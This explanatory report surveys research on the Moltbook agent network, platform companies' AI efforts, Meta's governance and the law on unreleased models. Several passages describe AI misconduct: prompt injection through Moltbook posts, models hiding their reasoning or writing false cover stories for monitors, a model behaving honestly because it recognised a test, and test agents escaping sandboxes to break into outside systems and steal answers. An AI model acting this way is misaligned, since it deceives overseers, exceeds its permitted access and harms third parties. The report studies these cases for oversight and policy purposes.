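*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record of Moltbook. Its October version covers the site's first eight months and includes about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by some 185,000 active agents, around 12% of the number registered. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day, though the site still received about 10,000 posts a day.

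Much of the activity followed patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attracted enormous attention while most got little, and a post ten hours old drew new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old. De Marzo and his co-authors suggest that agents may develop complex collective behaviour resembling that of human groups. The resemblance is in how attention is distributed, and it would appear whether the posts were jokes or discoveries.

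De Marzo and colleagues measured the depth of discussions, meaning the longest chain of replies, and their width, meaning the largest number of comments at any one level. Depth grew roughly as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, where n is the number of comments. A discussion with ten times as many comments was therefore about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep. The median depth was three levels. Agents mostly answered the original post and seldom built on each other's answers. The analysis leaves out posts with 100 or more comments, which hold about 62% of all comments, because the record of those threads may be incomplete.

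Studies of Moltbook's first weeks found little back-and-forth between agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Using a language model to classify the text, they also found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative link to what they were responding to. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that only 2.9% of the relationships between commenters were mutual. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the figure at 3.3% and Li at 1.1%, while human sites typically reach 20% or more. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions had no replies to comments, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, and most threads on Moltbook are much smaller.

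The studies differ on whether the agents kept order among themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that they did. Downvotes were almost absent, and open disagreement made up 0.01% of the links between comments. Feng and colleagues looked at how communities reacted to a flood of nearly 600,000 automated posts that claimed units of a cryptocurrency. They found 305 posts complaining about the flood, some in communities it had not reached, and interpret these complaints as agents enforcing norms. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 automated posts, and the study does not show that complaining reduced the flood.

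Voting did not sort good contributions from bad either. Longer posts attracted more comments, but none of the text features that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured, such as length or links, predicted upvotes well. The communities did not specialize by topic. The chess community, for example, discussed nearly every subject other than chess. Moltbook met only one of the conditions for solving problems as a group. It kept results, in the sense that old posts stayed online.

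The network passed ideas along well. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* found that short paths connected the agents and that the network had an influential core, so information could travel fast. In an example from Lewis, an agent belonging to a Muslim household in Singapore described *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying, as an early method of error correction. eudaemon_0 applied the idea to software, as a record of who had written and audited a program. More than 4,600 contributions by other agents later used the word, and over two-thirds of them named neither agent. Some agents extended the idea, for example to the question of whether an agent can trust its own memory files. Lewis's evidence covers only what agents said, and does not show that they became any more secure.

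### Harmful instructions and weak security

The case for taking Moltbook seriously rests on how many agents read one another's text while having access to their owners' accounts, and doesn't require that any of them became conscious. An agent may act on text it reads, so a malicious post can work as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Li cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory, in Norway, that 2.6% of the content it examined contained such attacks. At that rate, an agent that reads a page of posts every half-hour would soon encounter one.

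On 30 January, the agent eudaemon_0 catalogued incidents that illustrate the risks. One agent had discovered that it could reach its owner's passwords and browser cookies, another had accidentally deleted its own memory, and a third had posted a destructive computer command disguised as self-help advice. Lewis does not say that anyone confirmed these reports. eudaemon_0 also proposed a sensible defence, in which a helper without any passwords reads the site and passes only summaries to the main agent.

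Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the site for leaked secrets and harmful posts. They found 1,237 different email addresses and a handful of what appeared to be keys to cloud services, though they could not confirm that any of the keys worked. An automatic classifier labelled 27.6% of contributions toxic, manipulative or malicious, but this figure overstates the danger because the category is broad enough to include emotional flattery. Ten accounts produced a fifth of this material and received 368 upvotes for every downvote. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.8% of posts held about half of all the comments they had stored, because automated accounts had flooded those posts with spam.

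The most serious weakness may be the heartbeat, through which tens of thousands of agents fetched their instructions from one server every half-hour. The number of posts nearly halved when the site rewrote a page of text, and anyone who gained control of that page could have given all the agents a new task at once. Nobody appears to have done so, and individual models might have refused an obviously harmful order. But the danger exists even if the agents are not clever and do not cooperate with one another, and it grows as owners give them more access.

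### What the data cannot show about abler agents

The agents on Moltbook failed to solve problems together, but this is weak evidence about what networks of agents can achieve, because the site gave them no problem to solve and no way to test an answer. The controlled experiments, in which some groups outperformed single agents, are better evidence. No one compared the whole site with a single agent given the same computing power.

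Researchers also usually can't tell from the public record which model wrote a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profiles, and the record doesn't include private messages. The most agents were active in the first weeks, when they ran on models that are less capable than newer ones. Better models have presumably posted on the site since then, but among far fewer agents and without labels to identify them. Wilson and colleagues compared models on Moltbook and found differences in length, style and choice of community, but none of these measures ability.

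Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some habits changed with the site's instructions, while others, such as flattery and uniform vocabulary, persisted through every change. They attribute the persistent habits to the models. If they are right, a different checklist could make post authors return to their threads, and a different model might bring real disagreement. Both are predictions, since the redesigned checklist that prioritized replies came only four days before their data end and had little effect in that time.

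Agents elsewhere have cooperated without being told to. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines thousands of agents taking a timed test in June 2026. The agents found a small public wiki that they could edit from inside their restricted test environments, and began using it to help one another pass. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the wiki served as their memory. Unlike the members of Moltbook, they shared a goal and had a page that the next agent could build on. Even so, simple models in which each agent copies whatever it sees reproduced most of the group's structure, including how many agents gathered on a page and how they chose their names.

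## Social media companies as developers of advanced AI

Meta bought Moltbook as a small addition to its much larger effort to build superintelligence. The site's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the company's most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). SpaceX (which owns X), ByteDance (which created TikTok) and Google (which owns YouTube) also build their own models. These examples show that platform companies develop advanced AI, but it is harder to show that any of them is ahead because of its social network.

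Google is hard to classify. Its Gemini models are among the strongest available to the public, so if owning YouTube makes Google a platform company, a platform company is already at the frontier of AI. But without YouTube, Google would still have its search business, the AI chips it designs and its laboratory, DeepMind. Meta is a better test because its social apps brought in 99% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

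### Meta's second attempt

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, to a lukewarm reception. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes what followed, based on a podcast interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who co-authored the theory of deterrence by sabotage. Zuckerberg called Wang for advice, and two days later Wang sent a long memo in which he mainly recommended relying on a few exceptional researchers and being willing to start again from nothing. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI (*Life After Llama*), and Wang became Meta's chief AI officer.

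The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta kept the model's weights private, although it had released Llama's. In September the company launched Muse, a personal agent that runs errands for its users, and in October it released Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls "our first frontier model".

Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of "$100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025 and asking Wang whether the plan would work. According to Wang, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned several times that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The podcast was good publicity for both men, but Meta's accounts confirm the scale of the spending. The company expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice its 2025 total of $72.2 billion.

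### X, xAI and ByteDance

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it took over X in 2025. In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined business at $1.25 trillion. xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot built into X. Fortune (2026) reported that some countries blocked Grok for producing sexualised fake images of women.

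| | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| People using the social network | 3.64 billion a day | About 550 million a month |
| People using the AI assistant | More than 10 million had tried Muse by October 2026 | 117 million a month used Grok's AI features in March 2026 |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion, whole company | $16.4 billion, AI division only |
| Founder's share of votes | 61% | 85.1% before the company's shares were listed |

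The figures for X and Grok come from SpaceX's prospectus, as summarised in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026). The division's spending comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026).

ByteDance has similar assets in China. It runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and develops its own Seed models and a popular chatbot, Doubao. But American export controls restrict the chips it can buy. Unlike Meta and SpaceX, ByteDance does not file quarterly accounts with American regulators, so outsiders know less about its spending and it could more easily keep a large project secret.

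### What a platform contributes

Money is the most important thing Meta's social media business contributes to its AI development. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter. Most AI start-ups need investors to fund spending on this scale, while Meta can fund most of it from its ordinary business. Even so, its capital spending in the third quarter was $2.1 billion more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in. A year earlier, it had $10.6 billion left over after capital spending.

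The platform also creates liabilities. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta took a charge of about $10 billion that quarter for a settlement with American states over harm to young users. A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than two-thirds of its capital spending that quarter, over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

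X has been much less useful as a source of money for Musk's AI project, which depends on wealth that SpaceX built from other businesses. Before the merger with SpaceX, X's parent company, xAI, had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025. According to Stacker, cash from Starlink, the satellite internet service, is paying for the AI investment.

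A platform's second asset is data. Meta told Stanford CRFM that it trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its assistant, according to the *Meta Transparency Report*. X's users publish about 350 million posts a day. This material shows how people talk and what interests them, which should help an agent serve a particular person. There is less reason to think it teaches a model to prove theorems or design chips. Meta was already using its platform data for Llama 4, the model that disappointed Zuckerberg.

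Social media companies have a more plausible advantage in distribution. A start-up has to find its customers, whereas Meta can put a button in front of billions of people overnight, though they may not press it. By late October, 10 million people had tried Muse, equivalent to fewer than three for every thousand daily users of Meta's apps, but the agent had launched only six weeks earlier and only in the United States. Grok had reached about one in five of X's users by March. Wide distribution brings in income and feedback, but it cannot make a weak model strong. It could also spread a dangerous model very quickly.

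Meta could also run agents for its users on a far larger scale than Moltbook did. If a network of agents ever became more capable than its individual members, it could plausibly happen at a company with this many users. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, however, agents that each served a different user usually did worse than a single coordinator, so Meta would have to design how the agents cooperate as well as supply them.

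### Chips and researchers

Owning a social media platform does not give a company AI chips or people who know how to use them. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model (the model produced by pre-training). That kind of improvement requires chips and engineering, which users' posts cannot replace.

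SpaceX, which owns X, has the chips to train advanced AI, and Tunguz notes its claim to have built the first gigawatt-scale cluster for that purpose. But it rents a good deal of its computing power to Anthropic, a competitor and one of the leading developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If it paid the full fee throughout the third quarter, the $3.75 billion was about half of the SpaceX AI division's $7.56 billion in revenue. A company that expected its own models to be the most successful would have reason to keep those chips, but SpaceX may have had more than it could use, or needed the cash, since the division spent more than twice its revenue on capital projects.

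Even that position depends on other companies. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists obtaining enough power and graphics chips among the uncertainties in its AI plans. A company with enough money can buy chips and hire researchers over time, as Meta did, but Meta's rebuilding took more than a year and still left it behind the leaders.

### How the models compare

In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 21-point gap is large, although scores on the index are not proportional to intelligence. Meta claims leading results on a narrower set of tasks, which involve acting as a personal or professional agent. The two results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at tasks such as organising a wedding and still be well behind at science.

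The independent score is a better guide to general ability because companies choose which of their own results to publish, and Meta has been accused of manipulating tests of an earlier model. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta executive denying that the company had trained on test questions. The same article reports that Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, trailed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test.

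The score applies only to the version that Artificial Analysis tested. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which it initially offered only to subscribers of its coding service, and it may have better models that it hasn't shown to anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models too, so Meta would have a secret lead only if it had overtaken those as well as Claude Fable 5.2, and nothing in its public results suggests that it has. Meta also has a strong reason to release a good model soon, because its investors want a return on more than $100 billion. That reason would weaken if a model became more valuable for doing research inside the company than as a product.

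### Zuckerberg's case for openness and speed

Zuckerberg defended Meta's plans in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. His central claim is that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that people want different things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, and the best protection is to give everybody one. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking, where widely available AI would help people repair their systems as well as attack them.

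On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, because nothing outside the laboratory could check it. Speed matters because competitors copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month lead is valuable and a one-month delay could let foreign models pull ahead. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give governments partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that governments can repair critical systems before a release without delaying it.

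The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides and a judge decides between them. Biological weapons are different because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg concedes that this danger calls for extra humility, and recommends controls on physical materials and faster approval of medicines. But he would change course only if harmful examples began to appear, which is a poor plan if the first example could be a catastrophe.

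Billions of personal agents might also be a weaker check than they seem. If they all ran on Meta's models, they could share the same blind spots, like the copies of one model in the earlier calculation. Zuckerberg partly answers this by saying that several laboratories should offer models with different values. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he argues in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) that if everybody used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

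The argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg thinks that any laboratory that refuses to devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, and that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. He proposes that Meta and others spend some of their compute on self-improvement and the large majority on people's own goals. But if the self-improving system got 10% of the compute and became 100 times as efficient while people's agents stayed the same, it would account for 10 units of intelligence against their 0.9, or about 92% of the total. To keep it below half, its share of the compute would have to be under 1%. The plan can work only if developers pass the improvements on to everyone's agents almost immediately, or if several rival systems improve at the same pace. Zuckerberg mentions the second possibility but gives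 little reason to expect it.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, rejects the plan altogether. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He called for governments to arrange a pause. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* criticises the idea that an agent should adopt its user's values, arguing that Meta's open models already go along with users' racism.

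Critics also see the essay as self-interested, and it partly is. Zuckerberg defends distillation, which is most useful to companies that are behind. The essay does not mention advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI. Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay but has kept its strongest models closed. That is consistent with giving everybody access to AI, but it leaves Meta in control of the models. None of this refutes the warning about concentrated power, which Meta's critics largely share.

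### Who could stop a company from inside

In most public companies, unhappy shareholders can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. At Meta, other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, who owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of the votes because some shares carry more votes than others (Gioino, 2026).

In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) emphasises that Zuckerberg can now sell shares to pay for AI without weakening his control. But *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) cites a company filing showing that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion before he lost his voting majority. That is about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, so the old share structure did little to limit AI spending. The nonvoting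 shares would also help Zuckerberg pay a proposed Californian wealth tax.

Musk's control of SpaceX is at least as firm. SpaceX's *S-1/A* warned investors that Musk would decide the election of the whole board and that the company would use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules.

Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them, and he urged other laboratories to do the same. This is a real concession, but he can replace the directors, and their new power covers releases. By his own account, the most dangerous models are those a laboratory keeps for itself, which a review of releases might never cover.

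Meta's written safety rules go further in this respect. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It sorts models into three levels according to what they could do before Meta adds any safeguards:

| Level | What puts a model there | What Meta commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | It may release the model |
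| High | Releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | It releases the model only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Developing it further could contribute substantially, or releasing it would make a catastrophe possible in a way nothing else does and safeguards cannot prevent this | The same condition applies to release, and development continues only if the risk is "within acceptable levels" |

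An earlier version said more bluntly that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The new version still requires working safeguards before development continues, which could have the same result if read strictly, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is acceptable. It also commits Meta to assess the dangers of models it uses only internally, and to send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate".

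Either Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to Wang, decides whether the models are safe. Wang therefore leads the effort to build the models and also has the final say on their safety. The finance chief had earlier warned that the models had to succeed.

Muse Spark was an early test of the rules. Before its release, the evaluator Apollo Research found that it recognised safety tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and that it sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. The framework lists this awareness among the abilities that could make tests a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Meta released Muse Spark after concluding that it lacked the autonomy and harmful tendencies needed for a catastrophe. That decision may well have been right for a model of its ability, but the same finding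 would be much more worrying in a stronger model, because Meta would be relying on tests the model could recognise.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used numerical limits. A model could go out if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Numbers make a broken promise easier to spot, but a model that lies in 49% of such tests is hardly one to trust with its own supervision.

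Employees may be the strongest remaining check. Meta has promised to protect staff who report breaches of its framework. Wang's strategy relies on a few exceptional researchers, which gives them considerable power because a group of them could set the project back by leaving. They could use that power as a check only if they knew what the company was building and disagreed with it.

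## Unreleased models and what the law makes companies disclose

Outsiders usually know less about a developer's models than its employees do. By late 2026, the leading developers were doing important work with models they had not released and in some cases never meant to release. How much this matters depends on how capable those models are, what has gone wrong with them, and what the companies must disclose.

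### How far internal models run ahead

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

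The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many of their colleagues would disagree. But in their published replies, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The phrase "far more powerful" is unquantified, and evidence from earlier in 2026 suggests a smaller lead. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of major technology companies got access, to give them time to strengthen their systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of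 trend at exploiting flaws, but concluded that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model with a two-month lead can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on another unreleased Anthropic model, known only as Model 2. In August, the company described it as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one to Mythos. Employees used it heavily for coding, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to sell.

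The evidence of a large gap was stronger by November. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof for more than 150 years. The model is clearly extraordinary at mathematics when an expert guides it, but measuring how much better it is than the public model would require the same attempt with both. Unreleased models were probably several months ahead of public ones for most of 2026, and the lead may have widened in the autumn.

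Few of these models were secret from everyone. OpenAI briefed officials on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company also said publicly that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking capabilities at first. Model 2's existence was also public, but most outsiders had no way to check the companies' descriptions of their models.

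### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, after reducing their usual tendency to refuse such work. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and blocked researchers' access to it.

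*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described hundreds of agents coordinating the attack through a message board. This cooperation is more worrying than any on Moltbook. It fits the experimental results because these agents shared a goal and could tell whether they had reached it.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, 24 days before the company's disclosure. Staff traced the activity to agents moving through the network, but decided the test did not need to stop. In an August technical report, OpenAI described this and revealed that the agents had entered other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs.

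OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

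Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but the cases do show that an unreleased model is not necessarily the worst behaved.

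The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), these included attempts to create fake identities online, and all but two involved Mythos 5. Chan and Ortutay reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company. In September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

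By that time, Mills reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. Most had caused no known harm. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, so the number of incidents means little without the number of runs.

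Security experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the Hugging Face attack were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Both points are fair and count against the idea that an AI had begun to act for itself. They are less reassuring about oversight. Even an honest company can disclose only what it has found, and OpenAI misjudged an alarm, while Anthropic took three months to notice its earliest incident.

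### Why rules about releases miss internal use

Product rules usually apply when a company sells something. By then, an AI model may have been in use inside the company for months, and if the company never sells it, the rules may never apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in American and European law.

They point out that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more power. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, it may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Internal models also shape their successors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. A model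 with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successors before anyone outside the company had examined any of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that internal models could also help a few insiders seize power.

A law that covers internal models has to define when testing ends and use begins, but there may be no such moment. Employees try a model on small jobs, find it useful, connect it to more of the company's systems and gradually come to depend on it.

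Internal models also change more often than products, because no customers need a stable version. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools every day in February. By March the model may have very different abilities, but if the company decides for itself which changes are important, it can call each one minor and report nothing.

Regulators may not know that an unreleased model exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would need to know which developer to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying a model without complying, would apply only when the model is released outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally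 for years without detection unless an employee spoke up.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) calls the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and public reports. The European Union's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how the makers of the most powerful models can comply.

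| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
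| Does internal use count? | Yes for risk assessments and confidential summaries, no for public reports on models | The same | Probably, if the model does ordinary work for the company, but not if its sole purpose is scientific research |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
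| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $3 million about every six minutes. At that rate of revenue, its maximum European fine would be almost $8 billion.

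The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that companies use internally, not just those they release. A large developer must explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, though it may propose a different schedule. California has nearly the same provisions. Neither law defines "extensively", and Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive only summaries, with no independent way to check them. New York also requires large developers to register, but the registration form covers the company and its owners, not its models.

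The definition of a reportable incident is surprisingly narrow. In New York, a "critical safety incident" has to fall under one of these descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A catastrophe means more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
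3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth description could apply. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests might not protect it. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could reasonably decide that it did not have to report the most serious publicly known escape by AI agents. New York's 72-hour deadline might not have helped either, because the clock starts when a developer has facts that justify a reasonable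 belief that an incident has occurred, and in June OpenAI's staff looked at the alarm and drew the wrong conclusion.

California uses much the same definition, and its law was already in force. CalMatters notes that the law exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use such a request to find out whether OpenAI filed one. The state will publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised, combined information (Mayer Brown, 2025).

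The laws are weakest against the kind of secret project that people most often imagine. New York's requirement to submit summaries of internal risk, and its fines for failing to report, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell could train a frontier model in secret without having to send the state a summary. It would still have to report a critical incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against a secret government project. California's legislative findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be necessary.

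Illinois has tried to address the lack of independent checks with SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's summary with its records, which officials in California and New York cannot do. An annual audit would still miss much of what happens to a model that changes every day.

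SB 53 relies more on employees. Large developers must give staff responsible for safety an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and must update those who use it every month on the investigation. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent. This may be California's most useful provision for internal models, because employees can see things that regulators can't, but it still depends on an employee recognising a problem and risking their career to report it.

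### Europe's research exemption

The AI Act may cover a model that never leaves its developer, depending on how lawyers read several provisions together. The act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". It also treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper read these provisions as covering a company that uses a model for everyday work in the EU. The act might not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 if only staff outside Europe used it.

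The act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is narrow and meant for cases such as models that scientists build to study safety. They think it should not cover using AI to develop commercial models more quickly. A separate provision excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service.

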